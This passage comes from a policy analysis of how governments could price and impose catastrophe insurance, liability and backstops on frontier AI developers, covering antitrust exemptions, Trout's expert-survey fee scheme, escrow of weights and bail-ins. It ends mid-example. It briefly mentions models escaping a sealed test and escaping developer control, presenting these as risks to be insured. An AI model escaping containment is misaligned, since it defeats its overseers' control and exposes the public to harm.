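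Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues in his essay that coordinated pacing would benefit the whole group by giving developers time for safety work without costing them their commercial position. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, both responded favourably, an unusual degree of agreement among three fierce competitors. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown can protect the leader's position even if the leader's motives are sincere.

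AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to shield the companies from competitors. Senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

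Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, questioned the companies' sincerity because they wanted both more safety regulation and exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The requests can be consistent, since a company may want strict rules and still think competitors need to cooperate until the rules exist. But Ferguson had reason to be careful. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead favours a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

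A broadly worded antitrust exemption might protect the boycott that antitrust law now forbids. If Congress let developers agree to delay any model they considered too risky to release, they could agree that a model without public cover was too risky. Congress could avoid this by limiting the exemption to delays that an independent evaluator had recommended on safety grounds, and by excluding agreements about insurance, prices or public contracts.

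### What Bessent refused

On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee to be wary of any liability exemption for AI companies because "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Six days later, he told CNBC that the companies had warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield". He called this good business for them and bad for the American people.

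*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) attributes the 10 percent figure to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who gave it as his upper estimate for the next decade. None of the three steps in Amodei's essay is an exemption from liability for harm. Bessent may have been thinking of the antitrust request, which would also have protected the companies from a kind of liability. But permission to coordinate a slowdown would not stop an injured person from suing over a faulty model. Bessent may also have known of private requests.

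His description fits OpenAI's position in Illinois better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI had openly supported protection from liability for disasters there and Anthropic had opposed it. In the interview Pringle cites, however, Altman said governments needed to put guardrails around the technology and did not ask for protection from liability. Bessent's remarks are therefore not proof that the developers had jointly demanded protection from victims' claims.

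Bessent's refusal reflects the administration's wider preference for liability over new safety rules. He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said that developers "can slow down any time they want to". That is true of a developer acting alone. Trump has gone further, saying that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. Eastland reported that on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new White House task force told companies to report incidents immediately and remedy all the harm or face unspecified consequences.

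This policy leaves a gap because a judgment-proof developer can't pay in full, even if the government holds it responsible. Bessent said the government would not "take responsibility" for the companies, which seems to exclude a free indemnity. He did not say who would pay victims if a company ran out of money. He also did not rule out selling cover at a fair price, which the government could do while keeping developers liable.

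The refusal was also easy for the government because the companies were asking for permission to supply less, and by saying no, officials kept the supply they wanted. In a dispute over a backstop, refusing might leave the government worse off, because developers could respond by holding back a model or turning down classified work. The September requests show that officials could resist several large developers at once, but not what would happen if those developers had something to withhold.

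On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. A united industry might have won such light, uniform terms, but they may instead reflect what the government found convenient, as with the American banks in 2008. The president had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and the accord left out the antitrust exemption that companies wanted.

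### Anthropic's own bill

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft would require outside evaluators to check developers for catastrophic risks, but would let them certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would require evaluators to have a licence. A lawyer quoted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

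Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would also have to consider how much a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

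The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's and New York's, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. This was hard to reconcile with a June essay in which Amodei had worried that policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

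These conditions would have been lenient for every frontier developer, and Anthropic proposed them without any sign of a joint plan. A company doesn't need its rivals' agreement to ask for something that would also benefit them. Each developer even has some reason to leave the lobbying to the others, since it benefits either way. The draft therefore shows how one company's request could lead to uniform, lenient conditions.

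Hashim's more specific explanation is that Anthropic wanted protection from an administration that had already punished it. After the Pentagon blacklisted it, the company could reasonably want a judge to stand between it and an official who disliked it. This would also explain why Anthropic wanted weak government powers in October after opposing a liability exemption in April. A developer may accept strict rules where it expects to do well and resist them where it feels exposed. Two developers with different fears would then struggle to agree on one list of demands.

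Although the draft was lenient in some areas, Hashim thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape their developers' control, and on AI systems that carry out AI research. But safety advocates were furious, and Anthropic soon promised changes, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the company wrote the draft because policymakers wanted to see its published proposals as a bill. In the statement, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the draft had gone to only a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to have been written into legal text, and conceded that the wording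 on state laws was not precise enough. Mowshowitz objected that a company circulates a draft to show what it is asking for, so weak terms reveal what it would accept.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined stronger legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly AI could improve itself, and control the overall pace of development. The public reaction to the leak may have influenced the proposal, although Amodei had already supported several of the same ideas in September. Either way, Anthropic had to defend its requests to people outside the industry who had no interest in making them lenient.

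### Whether a backstop would unite them

The split in Illinois may exaggerate how divided developers would be in a negotiation over backstop premiums, since none of these episodes was such a negotiation. Anthropic objected that SB 3444 removed accountability. A backstop could limit what a developer owed and still pay victims in full, so Anthropic could support it without abandoning that objection. OpenAI would get the liability limit it wanted, and both companies could present the result as help for victims.

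The developers would still have to agree on the price of the backstop. Anthropic might ask for risk-based premiums if it expected a good rating, while a developer that expected a bad one would resist them. Lawmakers could test for this disagreement early by asking each company, separately and in public, whether it would accept a premium based on its own risk. If the answers differed, the government would know which developer to approach first. If every company asked for free cover, that would not prove they had conspired, because each has its own reason to want it.

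## Fixing prices and participation before negotiations start

A law that specifies the price of cover and which companies must pay it is close to the single final offer that left the five developers with nothing to gain by joining forces. Developers can still lobby against the law, but they can't individually hold out for better terms. Such a law needs several parts, and older insurance schemes show how an industry can evade most of them.

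### Who has to buy

If cover is voluntary, a developer can turn down an expensive offer and keep selling its models uninsured. Compulsory cover removes that option. It also stops the safest developer from leaving and pushing up the price for the others, as A did in the flat-charge example.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, contains a definition that a government could use to decide who must take part. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. The bill does not require insurance, but it would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Developers would then have more to lose by going without cover, which would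 help the government in any remaining negotiations.

A fixed compute threshold tempts companies to train just below it, and better methods let newer models do more with the same computing power. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Cristian Trout proposes counting "effective compute" instead, which multiplies the number of operations by an official estimate of how efficient algorithms have become. If algorithms had become four times as efficient, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶ and need cover. Developers could dispute the estimate every year, but dangerous models would soon fall below a threshold that never changed.

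Congress could require developers to buy cover both when they train a model and when they release one. A rule that applied only at release would miss models that do damage earlier, as OpenAI's did when they escaped a sealed test. The rule would still need to apply at release to include models trained abroad.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) compares two kinds of compulsory cover. In the first, many AI companies must carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete on price and study the risk closely only after claims came in. In the second, only the leading developers must buy cover, but they need at least $2 billion of it for named catastrophes, such as biological attacks, that insurers may not exclude. Trout prefers the second because an insurer that could lose $2 billion at once has to study the risk before any claims come in.

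A developer could defeat either version by insuring itself through a subsidiary, called a captive, so the 2025 paper proposes barring captives and accepting only insurers with a high rating for financial strength. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, according to CSIS, and Microsoft, Meta and Google already use them for other risks.

A harder problem is that insurers may not be willing to sell enough cover. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but supply would probably run out somewhere above $500 million. A law requiring $2 billion of cover would then amount to a ban, and developers would have a good argument for suspending it. The government could prevent this by having a pool or a public insurer ready to sell the rest on the day the requirement takes effect, at a price set in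 the law.

### A formula with a minimum charge

Florida has used a formula for hurricane cover since 1993. Every home insurer in the state must buy this cover from a public fund, which *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer* (Collier, Keys and Mulder, 2026) describes in detail. The fund sets premiums using a blend of hurricane models and the postcodes of the homes each company insures. Another formula sets the losses each company must bear before the fund pays and the most the company can then receive. Companies may choose whether the fund covers 45, 75 or 90 percent of their losses above that first amount, up to the maximum payment. In 2024–25, a company that paid $1 million for the highest level of cover bore the first $6.3 million of losses and could then receive up to $11.9 million.

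A formula for AI could charge each developer the expected cost of its cover, with an annual minimum of, say, 0.1 percent of the amount covered. A developer with $10 billion of public cover would then pay at least $10 million a year, even if a long run without disasters had pushed its estimated risk close to zero. The law should not suspend payments when the fund seems large enough, because a rule like that let most American banks pay nothing for deposit insurance for years.

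Setting prices by formula removes bargaining over each company's price, but companies can still dispute the numbers that go into the formula. Under the federal flood insurance programme, homes on the official flood plain cost more to insure, and towns and residents routinely challenged the maps. Many risky areas ended up labelled low-risk. Developers, who would have better lawyers, could contest a safety score or an efficiency estimate in the same way.

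A formula can also measure the wrong thing. Trout points out that the early nuclear fee depended on a reactor's power, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller reactor. A premium based only on computing power would reward smaller models but not safer ones.

### Who sets the numbers

Officials who want AI companies to invest may hesitate to charge them for the backstop. An independent pricing body would have no investment targets, so it should be less subject to the structural power that Lindblom described. Collier and colleagues propose such a body for home insurance, a federal reinsurer called US Re. It would have a scientific board with staggered terms, outside experts to review its risk models, and a long authorisation from Congress.

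The proposed long authorisation is meant to avoid the problems flood insurance has had. Congress has to keep renewing that programme, and each renewal has given legislators a chance to add subsidies for their own districts. When Congress failed to renew it in October 2025, homeowners could not buy policies for 43 days.

Trout would do the opposite and give an AI scheme an expiry date, so that it doesn't outlive its purpose. Both positions have merit, but Congress's repeated extensions of cheap nuclear cover suggest that expiry dates can help the industry more than the public. A compromise would be a permanent pricing body that must recalculate its prices on a fixed schedule.

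The body also needs its own income, or legislators could cut its funding whenever it raised a price. Britain's terrorism scheme, Pool Re, is funded by the premiums that insurers pay it. It has paid out £1.25 billion in claims since 1993 and has paid the Treasury £1.4 billion for the government's guarantee. The American terrorism programme, by contrast, charges nothing in advance.

Having its own income protects a public body's budget, but politicians can still interfere with its prices, as Congress did when it stopped the FDIC from charging most banks premiums. Developers could also influence who sits on the board, because few people understand frontier models well, and many of them work for a developer or might want to. Collier and colleagues accept that no public reinsurer would be fully safe from politics, especially as presidents gain more control over agencies.

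### A default that grows stricter

Some terms, such as safety conditions, may be too technical to settle in a statute, but the statute can still set what happens if talks on them fail. In the bargaining model, without a deal, a developer that could operate uncovered lost $4 billion and the government lost $1 billion, so the premium was $1.5 billion. If the law instead put any developer without a deal into a compulsory scheme that cost it $8 billion and cost the government nothing, the premium would rise to (8 − 0) / 2 = $4 billion, whether the developers bargained separately or together. If the scheme also got stricter every six months, developers would lose by stalling.

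The default must be one the government could tolerate. A high price is more believable than a threat to shut down every model. A shutdown would frighten developers, but it would hurt the government more, so nobody would expect officials to go through with it.

Trout's 2025 paper includes a default of this kind, a threat to make insurers pool the risk if developers don't form a mutual. A mutual would return any surplus to its members. Trout expects the compulsory pool to charge much more than a mutual would, and probably to spend less on preventing losses.

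The industry's best response would be to ask for more time. Insurers would probably support the request, because they don't want to join a compulsory pool either. An extension also looks harmless because it doesn't change any prices. The law could make delay less attractive by applying the default price from the original deadline and refunding the difference once the two sides agreed on a price.

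### Trout's survey of experts

These designs all need an estimate of how dangerous each model is. The scheme in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* gets one by asking people who might know, including the developers who will have to pay. It would work as follows:

1. Any developer training a model above a set level of effective compute must join.
2. A government agency lists possible disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
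3. At regular intervals, perhaps every year, the government asks outside experts and developers how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute.
4. It multiplies the likelihood by the harm to get a fee for each training run. If the combined answer is one in a thousand and the harm is $20 billion, the fee is $20 million.
5. In return, the government indemnifies the developer for the disasters on the list.
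6. The fees help to pay for safety research.

Respondents have little reason to think hard about the questions, and developers have a reason to understate the risk. Nobody can check the answers, because the disasters may never happen. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. Respondents earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, an answer's score could be the natural logarithm of its actual share of responses divided by its predicted share.

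| Answer | Share who gave it | Share the group predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 50% | −0.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 15% | +0.51 |

An answer scores well when it is more common than the group predicted, so respondents can't win just by following the crowd. Answering honestly raises a respondent's expected score because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who privately believes the risk is 1 in 100 will expect that answer to be more common than the rest of the group does, and so will expect it to score well. Respondents also earn points for predicting the others' answers accurately.

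The method is seriously limited because it rewards honest opinions, which may still be wrong. If every expert overlooks the same danger, the fee will be too low and nobody will lose points. Trout says the available tests of the method agree with the theory, but more tests are needed.

### Whether developers could coordinate their answers

Honest answers are a respondent's best choice only if most of the others are honest too. Five developers could agree to report no risk. Suppose the government averages the answers, and the independent experts' estimates imply a fee of $20 million. With 45 experts and five lying developers, the fee falls to $18 million. With ten experts, it falls to $13.3 million. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. But this gives less weight to developers' private knowledge, which is the main reason for including them.

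The government could also pay enough for honest answers that a developer wouldn't save money by lying. With 50 respondents, a developer that is the only one to lie cuts its fee by $400,000, so an honest answer would have to earn it at least $400,000 more than a lie would.

Trout's other defence is to calculate each developer's fee without using that developer's answers, so its answers affect only its competitors' fees. The five developers would still save money if they all agreed to lie, but each would do better to break the agreement and let its rivals pay more. Trout compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects are better off if both stay silent than if both confess, but each gains by confessing.

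That defence is weaker than it looks because the same companies would answer the survey every year, so a developer that broke the agreement could expect the others to retaliate the next time. Keeping individual answers secret would help, since the others could not be sure who had cheated. Developers also have a new reason to exaggerate, because each can now raise its rivals' fees without raising its own. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

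Developers might find it easier to influence the experts than to conspire with each other. They fund research, hire academics and decide who gets early access to new models. The scheme would ban developers from polling experts just before the official survey, because respondents who had seen the results would no longer be relying on their own judgement. A developer's widely read forecast could have a similar effect, but banning such forecasts would be much harder to defend.

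The fee would not be fully risk-based either. Trout's sample question is about a model trained with a certain amount of compute, regardless of who trained it, so two developers using the same compute would pay the same fee even if one had far better safeguards. The government could ask about each company separately, but the experts would then need access to internal information from all of them.

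### Spending the fees on safety research

One developer's safety research often helps its competitors, so each has a reason to let the others pay for such research. Trout would have the government match developers' contributions through quadratic financing, which favours projects with many backers. To find a project's total funding, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If five developers give $1 million each, the project gets $25 million, of which $20 million is public money, but if one developer gives the full $5 million, there is no match.

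A developer could cheat by splitting its $5 million among five organisations that appear independent. This would bring in $20 million of public money for a project that nobody else wanted. Trout acknowledges this risk and says the scheme would need basic defences.

If the fees are spent, they won't be available to compensate victims, so the Treasury would have to borrow after a disaster. But no fund would fill up either, so developers couldn't use the argument that got banks free insurance, which was that their fund was already full. Spending the fees on research may also keep the scheme from growing. NRDC's *A Federal Reinsurer Could Help—If It Serves the Public Interest*, a response to the US Re plan from an American environmental group, warns that a public reinsurer that does nothing to reduce the underlying risk could become a costly permanent backstop.

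### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can create moral hazard, but it can also make a company safer if the insurer inspects it, sets conditions or rewards good practice. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout examines when the second effect is larger, looking first at how poor the company's incentives were before it had insurance and then at how hard the insurer will work to prevent losses.

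Trout thinks frontier developers have poor incentives to prevent catastrophes. They may be judgment-proof, they are racing for market share, and they bear only part of the damage that an accident would do to the whole industry's reputation. The developer that releases a powerful model first may also be the one that most underestimates its risks. An insurer therefore has plenty of room to improve prevention.

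Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it sometimes made companies more careless about frequent, minor pollution, but it seems to have made them more careful about rare disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

The type of insurer can also affect how careful companies are. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the cover that reactor operators must buy, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds. Trout predicts that public compensation funds will encourage the most carelessness. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate.

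Insurers can also cut their costs without making anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point to cyber insurers, which have hired lawyers who help hide damaging evidence after a breach. Strict liability limits this because victims do not have to prove negligence.

### Whether a single insurer would resist underpricing

Competing insurers often charge too little in a new market because they want customers and data. Trout and colleagues think this happened in cyber insurance. Competition made it hard for any one insurer to insist on basic security, and premiums jumped when ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021. An insurer with no competitors can charge enough without losing customers to a rival. Requiring it to keep a high financial rating would also help, since rating agencies would object if it set prices too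 low.

A mutual also has reason to price carefully. If developer C pays too little, A and B have to make up the difference, and they know enough about AI to notice. Peer pressure and shared knowledge have helped mutuals in other industries reduce losses.

But this discipline stops at the attachment point. Suppose a mutual pays the first $10 billion of a loss and the government pays the rest. Its members care about preventing a $5 billion accident, because they would pay for all of it. They have less financial reason to care whether an accident costs $50 billion or $500 billion. They would also want a low price for the government's layer, and the mutual would give them a single negotiator, as in the five-developer example. The law should therefore set that price before the mutual is formed.

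### Using private prices as a guide

Private insurers may judge a new risk better than a government that wants the industry to grow. Early nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000 years. A later study found the insurers were roughly right, according to Trout and colleagues. If an incident cost $1 billion, the expected annual cost per reactor would be $2.5 million using the insurers' estimate and $50,000 using the government's.

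The simplest way to use this knowledge is to make developers buy a first layer of private cover. If insurers charged C three times as much as A, the government could do the same for the public layer. The private policy would have to cover the same kinds of disaster as the public layer, because a developer with many copyright disputes is not necessarily more likely to help someone build a weapon.

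Private reinsurers could also take a small share of every layer, and the government could base its own price on theirs. Suppose they cover 5 percent of a $1 billion layer and charge 8 percent a year. They receive $4 million, and the government charges $76 million for the other $950 million. This arrangement would be easy to manipulate. If a developer secretly paid the reinsurers $2 million to halve their price, the government's charge would fall by $38 million. To prevent this, the government could use several reinsurers, choose them itself and make their share much larger.

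A third source of prices is catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive yearly interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI. An independent index would rate each developer's safety, and developers with worse ratings would pay more. Regulators could make the bonds a condition of a licence.

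The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want a yearly return of 10 to 14 percent because the risk is uncertain. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is more than OpenAI could reportedly buy from insurers, but a tiny fraction of the losses a backstop is meant to cover.

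If the government copied the bond price, it would charge five to seven times the expected cost. Collier and colleagues therefore reject bond prices as a benchmark for US Re. Investors charge for tying up their capital as well as for expected losses, and the government can borrow more cheaply. Officials could try to estimate the expected loss from the bond price, but they would have to guess the size of the investors' extra charge. A 12 percent return could mean an expected loss of 4 percent or of less than 2 percent.

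Bond prices would be more useful for comparing developers or for spotting a sudden change. If investors demanded twice as much to cover one developer as another, officials would have a reason to ask why. AI Frontiers adds that if nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, the danger may be greater than developers had assumed. But investors might also stay away because a disaster that wiped out the bonds would probably hit their technology shares too. And a developer's friends could buy its bonds to make it look safe.

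### Whether anyone can price the risk

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell how risky one frontier developer is compared with another. The record so far supports them. CSIS lists AI losses ranging from a few hundred dollars, for bad advice from an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so insurers have no typical loss to work from and must largely guess at premiums.

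Trout replies in a 2025 paper that a crude price is still useful. An insurer can see how widely a company's models are used and in which industries. A premium based on those facts won't reward better safeguards, but it makes rapid expansion more expensive. To encourage safeguards, the insurer can refuse to cover companies that lack them.

Insurers' record with other catastrophes is mixed. They have priced cyberattacks reasonably well. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers about $3 billion, American cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of their premiums in claims. But neither insurers nor governments foresaw the September 11 attacks or the long closures of businesses during COVID-19. Trout concludes that insurers do well with dangers they have thought of, even when data are scarce, but badly with unforeseen ones; AI presents dangers of both kinds.

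This supports starting with simple prices and a minimum charge, then adding detail as evidence comes in. It is a poor reason to offer free cover, because a price of zero is also an estimate and is almost certainly less accurate.

### Whether a later Congress would undo it

In 2012 Congress voted to phase out flood insurance subsidies for older homes. Politicians from coastal states objected, and in 2014 Congress slowed or reversed many of the price increases. No statute can prevent a later Congress from making such changes. But the flood insurance programme tried again in 2022, with prices based on each property's risk, and as of March 2026 Congress had not overturned them, despite objections from some members.

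AI premiums might last longer than flood premiums did, because higher flood premiums hurt homeowners, who vote, while higher AI premiums would fall on a few unpopular companies. But those companies can spend far more on lobbying than homeowners can, and few voters would notice a small change to a formula. Requiring the pricing body to publish what each change would cost taxpayers would make it harder to grant a concession unnoticed.

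### Whether developers would leave

The charges discussed here would not drive a large developer abroad by themselves. At the top of the range insurers gave Trout, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which Trout thinks the major developers could afford. Smaller developers could buy less cover if they trained or sold less. If the law applied to every large model sold in the United States, a developer that moved abroad would also have to give up its American customers to avoid the charges.

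A small country has less bargaining power, so it could do better by agreeing on a common minimum charge with its neighbours. Even in the United States, a developer might delay releasing its best model until Congress lowered the charge. But if the same rules applied to its competitors and they kept selling, it would lose customers while it waited.

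## Making a single developer replaceable and its owners bear losses

A developer that holds back its best model loses customers only if they can buy from someone else. Britain had no substitute for the East India Company in the 1770s. Leicht writes that Britain supported the company with subsidies and protective laws because the empire would have lost much of its capacity for trade and administration if the company had collapsed. A government can avoid such dependence by making each AI developer easier to replace. It can also make sure that a failed developer's owners lose their money, so they have less reason to turn down fair terms and wait for a rescue.

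### Practising a switch

In the five-developer example, losing one developer cost the government $3 billion, and a developer that bargained alone paid a premium of $4.5 billion. If agencies became good enough at switching to cut that loss to $1 billion, the premium would rise to (12 − 1) / 2 = $5.5 billion, and the five would pay $27.5 billion in total instead of $22.5 billion. The government could spend anything less than $5 billion on preparing agencies to switch and come out ahead, even if no developer ever left.

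Much of that money would go on duplication, because an agency has to keep contracts, security clearances and working software for at least two models, and it may lose discounts by splitting its orders. It also has to test the switch, because instructions written for one model can produce different results on another. It could do this by running a tenth of its real work on the second model all year and moving everything across for a day every few months.

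A second supplier does not help if the same event stops both. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, all users lost access, not just foreign ones, according to the technology marketing blog Digital Applied (2026). Customers abroad who had switched to another American developer would still have depended on the same government. Practising a switch also does not help if all five developers refuse together, because there is no other developer to switch to.

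### Keeping a failed developer's models running

In an escrow arrangement, a developer deposits a copy of its model's weights with an independent custodian, who releases them to the government if a specified event occurs. If bankruptcy is the only trigger, a solvent developer can still refuse to supply its model. Adding refusal as a trigger would let the government keep the current model, so it would lose less when talks fail. Developers would strongly resist that condition because the weights are among their most valuable assets. They might also leave their newest models out of the deposit.

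A custodian also needs more than the weights. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that a developer's own code and data may be combined with licensed components and may depend on other companies' infrastructure. A useful deposit would include the software that runs the model, licences that survive bankruptcy and a reserved supply of computing power. Someone would have to update the deposit with every release.

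Each extra copy of the weights also gives thieves another target, and a thief could strip out the safeguards. The custodian could encrypt the weights and divide the key among several institutions, so that none could decrypt them alone. But the custodian would have to decrypt the weights to test that they worked.

Banking law shows how a government could handle a developer's failure. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, lists the main powers in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). Officials can take control of a failing bank, replace its managers, move its business to a temporary company and briefly stop its partners from cancelling contracts. An administrator with similar powers could run a failed developer's models for three months while customers moved elsewhere. The government would probably have to lend money for electricity and computing, and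 it would want to be repaid before other creditors. If a faulty model had caused the disaster, the administrator should be able to switch it off and run an older one.

These powers change what both sides expect to lose if talks break down. In the example where developers could operate uncovered, an expected rescue cut the premium from $1.5 billion to zero. If owners believed that officials would save the models but let the company fail, a developer without a deal would again lose $4 billion. If the powers also halved the government's loss to $0.5 billion, the premium would be (4 − 0.5) / 2 = $1.75 billion.

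### Models that no frontier developer controls

To resist a joint refusal, a government needs a fallback outside the group. In the example, losing all five developers cost the government $80 billion, and a united group received $10 billion for taking the cover. Suppose public or open-weight models cut that loss to $50 billion. The developers would still lose $60 billion, so the group would pay the government (60 − 50) / 2 = $5 billion. The fallback would leave the government $15 billion better off, three times the gain from practising a switch.

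Digital Applied names three capable open-weight models that came out within about ten days of the June shutdown. Two of them, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7-Code, are from Chinese companies. An American agency that ran them on its own machines would struggle to rule out hidden flaws.

Open weights also create risks, because criminals can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. If that copy caused a disaster, there might be no company that had paid premiums to cover it. A government that promoted open weights to get a better price from frontier developers could therefore face a larger uninsured risk. A public laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping its best weights private and giving access only to approved users, but it would have to keep training new models to stay useful.

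### The case for nationalising failed developers

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) argues that the two companies might be valuable to the public but not to investors. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. The best ones perform much alike, and free competitors are only a few months behind. If investors gave up on the companies, the essay proposes that the government take them over and split each in two. Research would go to bodies like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and the computing would be run like a public electricity or water utility. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. Investors and executives would get no generous payoff, and staff would earn civil service pay.

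A public developer would not withhold its models to get cheap insurance for shareholders. But taking over a developer after it collapses would come too late to help the government negotiate the backstop. A public laboratory that was already working would help more. A credible threat to take over failed companies without paying their shareholders would also help, because owners would lose no less in a bankruptcy and the service would continue.

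Some readers who commented on Schneier's website objected that the companies were not too big to fail and that buyers would take the useful parts. One pointed to a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion, and another feared that the present administration would use public models for authoritarian control. The essay's own premises also weaken its case, because if the models are nearly interchangeable and free ones are close behind, the country loses little when one company closes. The proposed pay cuts might also drive away the scientists whom Schneier and Sanders consider the companies' real strength.

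### Ways to make owners pay

A resolution plan explains how a company could close or change hands without interrupting vital services. Regulators already require such plans from the largest banks. A government would have to decide which AI developers must write one. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes applying rules for frontier AI to companies based on features such as their yearly spending on AI research or computing, and the same test could work here. A developer with a workable plan can't easily claim that its bankruptcy would cause chaos, so it has less leverage over the government. However, companies may write plans that satisfy an inspector but fail in practice.

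Debt that converts to equity makes lenders share the losses. Suppose a developer has $50 billion of assets and owes $20 billion on bonds, and a court awards victims $40 billion. The company now owes $60 billion and can't pay it all. If victims and bondholders rank equally, victims get about $33 billion. Under a "bail-in", officials cancel the bonds and give the bondholders shares instead. The company can then pay the victims in full and stay open with $10 billion of assets. The old shareholders lose everything, and the former bondholders own the company.

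Converting debt into shares creates no new money, so the victims of a $500 billion disaster would still get at most $50 billion. But it helps before a disaster, because lenders who might end up with shares in a ruined company will charge a risky developer more interest and press it to buy cover. A developer that holds out for a lower premium therefore pays higher interest while it waits.

A government could also ask for shares or warrants in return for cover, as the US Treasury did with banks in 2008. This could settle a dispute with a developer short of cash, but one that expects to grow fast would resist harder. Shares recover little of a subsidy. If a low premium saves a developer $100 million a year, a government that owns 5 percent of the shares gets back about $5 million of that. The shares would also be worthless after a disaster that ruined the company, just when the government needed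 money for victims.

Recoupment gives developers a reason to watch one another, and it could also break up a joint campaign for weak conditions. If developer A might have to pay $5 billion after a disaster at developer C, it would want C to face strict conditions.

### Letting the worst one fail

Owners may still expect help if several developers fail at once, because a government would not let them all close. Philippon and Wang (2023), in *Let the Worst One Fail*, accept that governments can't avoid such rescues but argue that a government can still choose which companies to help.

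The 2021 draft by Philippon and Wang models this for banks. Each bank decides how much to spend on safety, which lowers its profits in normal years and its losses in a crisis. The harm a crisis does to the economy depends on how far the banks' combined returns, *R*, fall short of the capital they need together, *K*. This shortfall therefore determines the best total rescue, *M*(*K* − *R*), and the government can divide that total among the banks in any way. If every bank gets the same, each spends too little on safety. If banks that did better than the median get more, each tries to stay out of the bottom half. The government can credibly promise this unequal split because it spends the same total either way.

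A small example shows how this divides companies that would otherwise gain by failing together. The two developers from the earlier discussion of rescues each have a 10 percent chance of failing over the next decade. Suppose a failure without a rescue costs the owners $100 billion, and the government steps in only if both developers fail. The table shows each developer's expected loss if the two are equally safe and officials break the tie at random.

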